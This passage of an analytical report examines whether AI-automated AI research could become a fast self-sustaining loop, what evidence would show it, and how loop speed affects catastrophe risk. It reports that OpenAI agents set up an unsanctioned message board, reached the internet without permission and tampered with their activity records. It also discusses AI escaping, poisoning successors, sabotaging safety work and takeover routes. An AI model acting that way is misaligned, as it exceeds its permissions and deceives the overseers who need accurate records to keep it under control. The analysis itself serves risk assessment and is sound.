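However, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also co-wrote a more careful paper with Chan and colleagues. They write that productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching that level. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar. The laboratories' strongest claims are mostly about where the trend is going.

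METR found that Anthropic's public report had understated how much AI was speeding up AI development. Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate what its models can do, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

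METR found that people still direct the work at Anthropic and mostly use AI as an assistant. In McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, and no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress.

thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from these findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The findings are too uncertain to support a date that precise. METR's data suggest that the pace roughly doubled once, and the same data would fit a pace that keeps rising or one that levels off at about twice the old rate.

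## What evidence would establish a fast loop?

Telling a lasting acceleration from a one-time jump takes a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as this one:

Evidence would establish a fast loop if it showed that, over several generations of models and with constant compute and staff, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took less time than the one before. It would also have to show that this happened because better AI raised research output more than the growing difficulty of research lowered it, and that one turn of the loop takes months.

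If a laboratory with constant inputs needed 9 months for one doubling, 10 for the next and 11 for the one after, the loop would not be sustaining itself, however much of the work AI did. If each turn of the loop took three years, it might sustain itself but wouldn't be fast. One unusually short doubling wouldn't confirm the hypothesis, because people sometimes make breakthroughs without much help from AI.

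No laboratory keeps its compute and staff constant, so most of the tests below estimate what would have happened if one had.

### Three signs that are not enough

Spending alone can make benchmark scores rise steeply. On the figures used earlier, the ECI should rise about 17 points a year if training compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency triples. A company that increased its training compute 10-fold in one year, with the same efficiency gain, would gain about 22 points, so its models would improve 30 percent faster with no help from AI. METR could rule out this explanation at Anthropic because it saw the company's compute data, which outsiders can't see.

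The share of code that AI writes is limited as evidence of a fast loop because it can't go above 100 percent. Once it reaches 95 percent, it can barely rise further, no matter how much research speeds up. A company can also raise it by paying for more coding agents.

A large uplift is more relevant evidence, but a company can buy that too. Suppose each researcher goes from using five AI agents to ten, all running the same model, and gets more done. The uplift has grown because the company is spending more, so it will stop growing once the budget levels off.

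### Counting the work behind each improvement

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) proposes counting a process as recursive self-improvement only if each successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Progress can speed up and still fail this test if people keep adding resources. One sign that resources are growing is that people and coding agents made 7.38 billion commits on GitHub in September 2026, over five times the total for September 2025.

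A self-sustaining software loop passes this test if "work" means computation, even though the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration allows each doubling to take more research effort than the last. With an r of 1.5 and no duplicated effort, each doubling takes 1.6 times as much effort as the last in researcher-equivalents, but only 0.79 times as long. On a fixed stock of chips, it therefore also takes 0.79 times as much computation.

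That suggests a test for which nobody has to freeze a budget. For each doubling of efficiency, a company adds up the computation and the staff hours that went into its research. If both totals keep falling, constant inputs would have produced an acceleration too. If staff hours fall while computation rises, machines are replacing people, which doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. (The test assumes that one doubling is as good as another, and that larger teams aren't more productive per person merely because they are larger.)

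### Efficiency inside the laboratories

A company can run this test only if it knows when a doubling has happened. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance, ideally for both training and running models. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024, so the public figures are getting worse as they become more important. Tadepalli found that knowing this yearly rate would reduce uncertainty about an explosion more than knowing all his other inputs combined.

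The company should make the measurement at several model sizes. If a new training method helps a lot at the largest scale but hardly at all at a fixed smaller one, some of the apparent progress depends on the growing supply of chips. The company should also measure each kind of improvement separately. Faster kernels with no gain in model design would suggest a temporary speedup.

Burtsev defines research capability by the lowest cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to the same standard at constant prices. Holding prices constant is useful because otherwise a fall in chip prices could be mistaken for a better algorithm.

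### Where the money goes

Estimating the returns to research effort also requires knowing how fast effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that growth as an average of the growth in staff, experiment compute and compute for running AI researchers, weighted by each one's share of research spending.

The weights given to each input can determine whether r is above or below 1. Suppose efficiency quadruples in a year while staff doubles, experiment compute triples, and compute for AI researchers grows 20-fold. If staff accounts for 40 percent of spending, experiment compute for 55 percent, and AI researchers for 5 percent, r is about 1.3. If the shares are 30, 40 and 30 percent, r is about 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on AI researchers' share of spending or its growth.

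The calculation is also valid only while progress is steady. In the underlying equation, progress speeds up exactly when the measured ratio is below the true returns, so the method could give a reassuringly low figure early in an explosion.

The spending share would also allow a rough check of the loop's strength. If a company spends its money well, 1 percent more AI researchers should raise research effort by 1 percent times their share of the research budget. Older estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues imply that one extra ECI point is worth about 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. In their calibration, the loop sustains itself only if each point raises research effort by about 15 percent. Together, these figures imply that AI researchers would have to take up at least half of research spending. At the low end of the range, even all of it would fall slightly short. These estimates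 come from two separate studies of older models, and they may miss what a smarter researcher can do that many weaker ones can't. Even so, a share near 60 percent would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop than a share near 5 percent.

### Comparing one model with the next

Estimates of uplift usually compare the newest model with no AI, but the loop depends on how much a new model adds over the previous one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7. Under the same calibration, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

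Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability. A laboratory could run one with little disruption by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. But if similar tasks typically vary in length by a factor of two, the trial would need nearly 400 tasks in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent gain in output. It would be much better to compare models five ECI points apart. At the threshold, the newer model should about double research output, so 16 tasks per group could be enough.

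Such a trial would still measure tasks, but the threshold is about the whole laboratory's output, including work that is waiting for chips. It would be better to measure whole projects, though a laboratory has far fewer projects than tasks.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If adding people stopped improving the results on a wide range of tasks, the research would probably be close to full automation. The comparison is hard to repeat over the years because the human participants differ in skill.

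### Changing labour and compute on purpose

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for experimental evidence. The ideal experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, to see whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

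The survey is probably too weak to settle much. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips. It uses the earlier formula for labour and compute, in which a lower ρ means labour is a poorer substitute for compute.

| ρ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| −0.4 | 1.38 times | 2.4 times | 3.9 times |
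| −0.2 | 1.40 times | 2.8 times | 6.0 times |
| 0 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

No manager can tell 1.38 from 1.41, yet 1.38 implies a ceiling of 6 times today's pace and 1.41 implies no ceiling. The difference becomes clear only with far more labour. A company can multiply its AI agents by 100 but not its staff, so the version with AI labour may be more informative as well as cheaper.

If 100 times as many agents barely helped, the cause could be a shortage of chips or the limits of the agents themselves. Repeating the experiment with more compute would help show which. The laboratory would also have to test the resulting improvements in a large training run, because the dispute is partly about whether small experiments reveal what works at scale.

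### Waiting for compute growth to slow

If compute growth slows, as Epoch AI expects, it will provide a natural experiment.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast that, without a strong software loop, METR's time horizon would double only about every 14 months if compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year. If the horizon kept doubling every four months for a couple of years despite that slowdown, compute growth could no longer explain the trend, and a self-sustaining software loop would become much more likely.

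Researchers would first have to check that the company hadn't moved chips from customers to research, hired many more people, or relied on ideas it had already found. METR would also need much longer tasks than it has now.

### Indicators and company thresholds

Of the 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the most relevant to the loop are compute efficiency, the number of researchers and how they spend their time, how the company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Each is ambiguous on its own. The number of researchers may fall because of automation or because the company had a bad year, and compute's share of research spending can rise because experiments got larger.

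Other metrics concern oversight. They include how many defects people find in AI-generated work, which actions AI may take without approval, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. These would show whether people could still control a fast loop, but would not establish that one exists.

Anthropic's safety threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is based on the speed of progress. That is a sensible reason to require more safeguards, because very fast progress is dangerous whatever drives it. But a company could pass the threshold, a factor of 2, through a one-time jump, and a weak self-sustaining loop could stay below it for years. A threshold for the loop itself would have to be based on the change between model generations, for example gains above 15 percent per ECI point for several models in a row.

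*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish metrics on productivity and the use of AI in research, but that neither has proposed values at which those metrics would trigger limits.

### Who gets to see the evidence

Almost all the decisive data belong to the AI companies. They use new models internally before releasing them, so research could become heavily automated before outsiders notice. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators to report.

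Figures that companies publish voluntarily are weak evidence, because each company chooses what to report. Strong results attract customers and recruits, so a company has reason to publish them and leave out weak ones. It can also have reason to understate its progress, if a high number would alarm the public or bring stricter safety requirements. METR found an understatement in Anthropic's public report, but only because the company let it compare the report with internal data.

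Companies have good reason for secrecy, because details of what speeds up research would help competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals could hide a fast loop at one company, but they would help detect a self-amplifying loop that two laboratories form through each other's discoveries, even if neither has one alone.

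Chan, Winter and colleagues also propose placing independent auditors or supervisors inside AI companies, citing American nuclear and bank regulation as models. This would address the doubts about self-reporting better than publishing more statistics, because an auditor who sees the raw data can notice when a company has changed what it counts.

### Proof may come too late

A gentle acceleration is hard to detect. Suppose r is 1.5, the first doubling takes 9 months, and p, which measures how much extra labour speeds up research, is 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's central guess. The next three doublings then take 8.4, 7.8 and 7.3 months. Published estimates of today's doubling time range from less than five months to more than eight, so a 7 percent change from one doubling to the next would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. The doubling time would take more than three years to fall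 to 6.4 months.

If automation also made progress 8 times as fast at the start, the same five doublings would take about five months, and the company's software would then be 32 times as efficient. Everyone inside the company would notice, but outsiders relying on an annual report might learn of it only afterward.

In the fastest of Burtsev's scenarios, capability reaches AGI after 4.5 years and ASI less than six months later. The reproduction number is nearly 4 from the beginning, so someone measuring the feedback directly would have years of warning that a benchmark curve might not give. Burtsev chose the inputs to show what the model can do, but the scenario is still a good reason to measure the strength of the loop before its effects are obvious.

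Waiting for certainty would therefore be a mistake. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that governments should prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, since it may be too late to act once an explosion begins. They concede that nobody has yet precisely defined when an explosion begins. A workable plan would respond to early, ambiguous signs with small, reversible steps, such as an outside audit, and keep disruptive ones, such as a long pause, for stronger evidence.

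An observation should raise confidence in a fast loop only to the extent that it is more likely with such a loop than without one. The table applies that standard to the main kinds of evidence, and the delays it lists are rough estimates.

| Observation | Effect on belief in a fast loop | Who holds the data | How late the signal comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rise faster | Small increase, or almost none if compute growth also rose | Public, except for compute | Months after the company first uses the model |
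| AI writes nearly all the code | Almost none | Companies | Months |
| Running AI researchers takes over half of research spending | Moderate increase | Companies | One quarter, with regular reporting |
| Several models in a row add over 15 percent to laboratory output per ECI point | Large increase | Companies | Two or three generations |
| The gain per ECI point stays near 5 percent | Large decrease | Companies | Two or three generations |
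| 100 times the AI labour barely speeds up research on fixed compute, but does with more compute | Large decrease for the software loop | Companies, if they run the experiment | Months |
| Doublings of efficiency take less and less computation and staff time | Very large increase | Companies | A year or more, by which time the loop may be well under way |
| Doublings take more and more computation, even as AI does more of the research | Large decrease | Companies | A year or more |
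| Capabilities keep accelerating after compute growth slows | Very large increase | Partly public | Years, since the slowdown has to come first |

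## How does the speed of a loop change the risk of catastrophe?

A fast loop makes catastrophe more likely mainly because laws, safety tests and physical defences don't speed up as much as AI does. The loop's speed affects forecasts for the next few years much more than forecasts for the century, because a slow loop has its own dangers, which have longer to build up.

### Less time to respond

Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. At today's pace of progress, the models the agency first oversees will be two years more advanced than the ones lawmakers had in mind. If AI progresses 10 times as fast, that gap will equal 20 years of progress at today's pace.

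Chan and colleagues give the fullest recent version of this argument. A fast loop would bring forward dangers that advanced AI may pose anyway, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks, mass unemployment and loss of control over AI. Governments would have less time to agree to slow down or to give up a dangerous technology altogether. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build, so they would come too late if work on them started only when the capabilities arrived. (The benefits of AI, such as new medicines, would also come sooner, so slowing down has a cost.)

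OpenAI similarly warned in its 2023 safety framework that a burst of self-improvement "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", a line quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Tom Davidson told Transformer that it is most important to go slowly during the period when the most extreme risks emerge.

Developers would also have less experience with each model before the next one arrived. Some faults appear only in use, as they did with Mythos Preview. If a successor came after three weeks instead of six months, staff would have much less time to find such faults before they started relying on a new system.

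AI can also speed up safety research. A company with a million AI researchers could have many of them look for faults, and Chan and colleagues accept that this might help a great deal. But the company has to choose to use scarce compute for safety, and it has to be able to trust the results. Some safety work also has to wait for slow feedback from real use, however many AI testers the company has.

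### When attack speeds up more than defence

Faster progress would be less worrying if it helped defenders as much as attackers. Chan and colleagues expect this to be roughly true in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, where both sides can work at the speed of AI. Even there, human procedures may slow defenders down. A hospital may have to test a security update and schedule its installation, while an attacker can start straight away.

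The mismatch is worse in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. A model that can help design a pathogen might also arrive before good safeguards against its misuse.

AI can open such a gap by speeding up research, because research can be a larger share of the work on a weapon than on the defence against it. Suppose each takes 24 months to develop, research is 90 percent of the work on the weapon but only half of the work on the defence, and AI makes research 10 times as fast. The weapon then takes 4.6 months and the defence takes 13.2, so if both projects start together, the weapon is finished almost nine months before the defence.

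One of the main replies to the argument from speed is that physical steps slow attackers too, and the same calculation supports it. If half of the work on the weapon is also physical, both projects take 13.2 months and the attacker gains no lead. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI far better than people at most things might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. This is a good reason to doubt that a software explosion would immediately produce new kinds of armies or factories. It is a weaker reply for hacking, which needs few physical steps, and for pathogens, which spread by themselves.

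Governments can also do some of the slow work early. If they have already built vaccine factories and stockpiled protective equipment, the physical part of the defence takes less time once the threat appears. The danger therefore depends on preparation as well as speed. Chan and colleagues describe the direction of the mismatch but don't estimate its size.

### Losing sight of the research

As AI takes over AI research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could then "poison" the development of its successors. It could also escape the environment it was supposed to work in.

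The break-in at Hugging Face shows that the second possibility is more than theoretical. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This happened without a fast loop. But OpenAI had time to stop and tighten its security before it trained much more capable models, which would have been harder if those models had been only days away.

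Automation causes much of this problem by itself. A laboratory where AI does all the research could lose its human expertise even if progress were slow, but a slow loop would give people time to notice the loss and train more staff.

AI could also either help or harm safety research. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, suggests that AI systems with reasonably good goals would help make their successors safer, and those successors would help more. Systems with bad enough goals might sabotage the work while pretending to do it. If that is right, a fast loop makes the first few generations matter more, because people have little time to find out whether the systems are helping or sabotaging the work.

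### A larger lead for whoever is first

When progress speeds up, the difference between two companies' models can grow even if the companies stay the same number of months apart. Suppose one company is always four months behind the other. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 12 months, the leader's software is about 1.26 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency doubles every month, the leader's software is 16 times as efficient.

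Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one in this way, perhaps first in cyberspace. Its rivals might threaten or attack it before that happened. A small group with secret access to the best systems could also use them to persuade important decision-makers. Later, if AI did the work of officials and soldiers, someone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

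The main reply is that technology spreads. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and they accept that this spread could preserve checks on power. If progress became 8 times as fast and the delay shrank to two weeks, the leader would be no further ahead in capability than before. But if copying still took four months, for example because a company kept its best models to itself, the lead would be much larger. A software lead also can't decide a war on its own, and using it to win one may require chips, factories or weapons that the leader doesn't have.

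### From dangerous AI to a catastrophe

Each of these steps could make a disaster more likely without making one inevitable. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a gap between AI's capabilities and society's ability to control it, which widens if capabilities grow faster than control. They point out that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be. A gap that stays the same can also already be too wide.

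They divide the usual route to human extinction into stages:

- AI contributes to something hazardous, with serious effects in the real world.
- The effects spread widely.
- Attempts to stop them fail.
- Civilisation suffers a catastrophe.
- People fail to preserve or restore what they would need to survive.

Evidence for one stage does not automatically support the others. A model's ability to break into well-protected computers is some evidence for the first stage, but it doesn't explain why people in every part of the world would die. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a separate argument for each transition between stages.

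The speed of the loop matters most when people are trying to stop the harm, because they may run out of time. It has less effect on whether remote communities could survive a collapse. A forecast of a disaster that kills millions therefore depends more on the loop's speed than on the prospects for recovery, while a forecast of extinction depends on both.

### Catastrophe without a fast loop

Catastrophe could also come without a fast loop. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a route in which superhuman AI gradually comes to control the future by accumulating power and resources.

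*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how people might lose control slowly. Economies and governments depend on people. Workers receive around 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse an order. The paper argues that this dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want, perhaps even more than voting does.

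If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions can keep running without most human participation. Companies that insist on human approval of every decision may lose to companies that don't. Countries face similar pressure from their military and economic rivals. Institutions could stop depending on people in this way even if nobody plans it and no AI system seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from exports such as oil, so they depend less on their citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies might have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Culture could also lose a safeguard. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, but it could survive if AI systems kept spreading it.

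Trying to fix one problem can make another worse. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it for money, which would shift power from them to the state.

People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose, for illustration, that people direct 95 percent of an economy and AI systems direct 5 percent. If the human part grows by 3 percent a year and the AI part by 20 percent, after 20 years people direct 1.8 times as much as before, but only 47 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

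A slow loop gives this kind of competition and dependence more time to develop. The process might not require a self-sustaining loop, because AI could eventually replace workers even if human researchers improved it at an ordinary pace. The process also need not be very slow. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, expects most of the danger from gradually ceding control to fall between 2030 and 2040.

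There is little direct evidence so far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) was a large-scale study of real conversations with AI assistants. Some assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, such as those that depend on a user's values, and the users appeared to follow them word for word. In user feedback data, conversations that could disempower people became more common over time, for reasons the researchers could not determine. These findings are a reason to watch how individuals use AI, but they don't show that governments or economies are slipping out of human control.

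### Who would lose power?

Critics of gradual disempowerment often accept that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. As *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out, people who lose their wages may still own shares, buildings and chips. If AI systems don't own property, the income from their work goes to the people who own them. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax them heavily and give the money to people. On this view, the likely result is an extreme concentration of power among human owners and officials. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is 10 times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

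*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a legal form for AI agents called the "A-corp", says that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if A-corps accumulated a large share of the economy.

These rights are valuable only if someone can enforce them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues formally that trade and property rights protect people only while AI has something to lose by ignoring them. In the model, cooperation is safe only if the AI would lose more by doing without people and fighting them than it would gain by taking the resources they need. If people need 10 units of resources, and the AI would lose 7 by doing without people and 5 by fighting them, it gains nothing from a conflict. If it no longer needs people, its loss falls to 5 and the protection fails.

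That argument assumes an AI that wants the resources people have, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who expects well-aligned AI. But the same model can describe a conflict between the people who control the AI and everyone else, whose safety would then depend partly on how much the controllers care about them. Owning shares may not be enough to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

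It is therefore easier to see how most people could gradually lose power than how everyone could. A forecaster who counts permanent rule by a small elite as a catastrophe should take the risk from a gradual loss of power more seriously than one who counts only extinction.

### Can people correct a slow process?

A slow process also gives people time to notice it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that society could study the problem as it emerges and, with help from more capable AI, respond much better than it could today. A few governments and companies would control the leading systems, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate once they understood that they too were losing control.

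Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that counteracts it. People reinterpret what is happening to them, form movements and oppose technologies they dislike. Local opposition to data centres is already a small example. The objection is a reasonable criticism of any account in which society drifts towards disaster without resisting.

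Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual means of resistance may get weaker as people need them more. A strike has little effect if AI can do the strikers' work, and an automated police force can't refuse to break up a protest. Time therefore helps most while people still have bargaining power. Waiting for clear evidence of disempowerment would be risky if the process that produced the evidence also reduced people's ability to act on it.

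The critic also tried to write a more convincing version of the scenario. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several groups of countries compete, customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them, and people who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it. The critic found this version more persuasive than expected but still thought changes that large were unlikely.

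Resistance has dangers too. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives. For example, rival states might go to war if they believed that one of them was about to start a fast loop, even if r later turned out to be below 1.

### Onset and speed

A loop's onset, the date it becomes self-sustaining, is separate from its speed after that. A very fast loop that starts in 2045 adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe by 2030, apart from what people do in anticipation. A slow loop that starts in 2027 might also add little by then, because it would not have had time to change much.

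Most arguments for a catastrophe within a few years therefore require that the loop starts soon, that it runs fast, and that the safeguards fail. If, for example, each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. The evidence doesn't yet establish even that the loop will start soon, since the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's loop below the threshold, though the loop is getting stronger.

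Without a fast loop, the near-term risk is small but not zero. A large one-time jump in the pace of research would also leave people less time, even if progress then slowed down. AI Impacts mentions that minds only slightly better than ours might be able to come up with highly destructive ideas. If so, a model not far beyond today's could help cause a disaster without any loop.

A forecast of catastrophe by the end of the century could come true even if the loop doesn't start early or run fast. Catastrophe could follow a fast loop that starts late, decades of slow acceleration, or steady progress with no self-sustaining loop. Safeguards would still have to fail, but there would be much more time for that to happen.

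A later start to the loop should generally be safer, because people would have more time to prepare, but it could also make the loop more abrupt. A company that automated its research in 2035 would probably have far more chips than it has now, so it could run many more AI researchers from the first day.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how a forecast depends on when a loop starts and how fast it runs. The definition of catastrophe is the same throughout, and "by 2030" means by the end of that year.

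| Possibility | Weight | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Adds to the 2030 total | Adds to the 2100 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loop | 20% | 20% | 25% | 4 points | 5 points |
| Slow loop | 50% | 1% | 15% | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |
| No self-sustaining loop | 30% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.06 points | 1.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | | About 4.6% | 14% |

The fast loop accounts for almost 90 percent of the risk by 2030 but only a little over a third of the risk by 2100. The next table varies the weight on a fast loop and scales the other two weights up or down in proportion.

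| Weight on a fast loop | Total risk by 2030 | Total risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 14% |
| 40% | 8.4% | 16.8% |

Doubling the weight on a fast loop from 20 to 40 percent raises the near-term risk by about 85 percent and the long-term risk by about 20 percent. On these numbers, someone who becomes certain that a fast loop is impossible would have little reason to worry about a catastrophe by 2030, but should still put the risk by 2100 above 11 percent.

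The 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 with a fast loop depends partly on when the loop starts. That figure could come from a 50 percent chance that the loop starts early enough, multiplied by a 40 percent chance that it then causes a catastrophe by 2030. The 25 percent chance by 2100 would follow if a loop that started later had only a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, because people had prepared. If new evidence halved the chance of an early start to 25 percent, without changing how fast the loop would be once it started, the total risk would fall from 4.6 to about 2.6 percent by 2030, but only from 14 to 12.5 percent by 2100.

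The total risk by 2100 is more sensitive to how dangerous a slow loop is. If a forecaster finds the case for gradual disempowerment convincing and raises the 2100 risk under a slow loop from 15 to 30 percent, the total rises from 14 to 21.5 percent, a bigger change than doubling the probability of a fast loop would make. The total risk by 2030 stays at 4.6 percent.

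## How much do forecasters disagree because of loop speed?

Different views about loop speed explain much of the disagreement about when AI will surpass people, but much less of the disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In two studies that asked about both, sceptical forecasters kept their estimates of catastrophe risk very low even when they assumed extremely fast AI progress.

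### From superhuman coding to superintelligence in a year

The best-known fast forecast is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind the scenario's later stages, starting from a "superhuman coder" that they assume arrives in March 2027. A company could then use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

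For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess how long people would need to reach it on the same hardware and without AI help. Then they guess how much faster AI would make software progress, and let that speed-up grow gradually from one milestone to the next.

| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | About 4 months |
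| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | About 5 months |

The first speed-up is only fivefold because coding is just one part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland think coding itself might go 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for the results.

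The forecast depends almost entirely on the loop. The three steps add up to 118 years of human research. If the speed-up stayed at 5 times, they would take almost 24 years, and superintelligence would arrive in about 2050 instead of 2028. If the speed-up rose to 25 times and then stopped growing, superintelligence would arrive in about 2032. So two people could agree on when AI will write code better than any human and still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive.

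Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They think the last step might take people working without AI anywhere from 2.4 to a million years. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### What the AI 2027 team changed

The team has revised its forecasts several times. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland responded to feedback in May 2025, a month after publication, by moving his estimate for the superhuman coder somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then predicted full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the earlier model had. A significant part of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it has fully automated coding.

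That change shows how a weaker feedback loop can make its later stages arrive later. Suppose people alone would need six years to automate coding. If AI doubles their pace on average, they need three years, but if it raises their pace by only 20 percent, they need five. In 2026 the team moved its dates slightly earlier again.

METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a rough check on the speed-ups. In the earlier calculation, the company's software progress was 2.8 times as fast as before. The same arithmetic gives 1.4 times without AI's help. AI was therefore roughly doubling the pace of software progress in October 2026. To match *AI 2027*, that factor would have to reach 5 by March 2027. This is possible, but it would need a much steeper rise than METR has measured so far. (The true factor may be somewhat above 2, because AI was already giving researchers some help in the period METR used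 for comparison.)

### Forecasts for 2028

People can also agree that AI will automate research but disagree about what would follow. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* considers outcomes ranging from a 20 percent increase in the annual rate of efficiency gains to a tenfold increase. Its author thinks different intuitions about the size of this increase explain many disagreements about near-future AI and how strictly to regulate it.

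Jack Clark puts the chance of an AI that can build its successor alone at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. These odds are for automation, not for how fast the loop would run. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his odds imply about a 43 percent chance that it happens in 2028 if it hasn't happened already (30 of the remaining 70 points).

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 18 people to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. Eight were experts in AI forecasting, and ten were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions.

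METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better algorithms. If training compute doubles and algorithms need half as much of it, effective compute quadruples. The pace of progress would count as having tripled if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

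These figures are compatible with Clark's 60 percent. A laboratory might automate its research without tripling the pace, for the reasons given in earlier sections. Even if it did, an AI that could build its successor only in late 2028 would arrive too late to allow two years of such progress by the deadline. Clark also made his forecast about nine months after METR published the study, so he could take newer models into account.

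The two groups in METR's study gave similar forecasts for a case in which AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, with medians of 20.5 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. Good results on tasks lasting a day would change their forecasts little, since many already expected those. They disagreed more about a case in which a panel of experts concluded that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a tripling was more likely than not, but some of the superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

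### Slower forecasts

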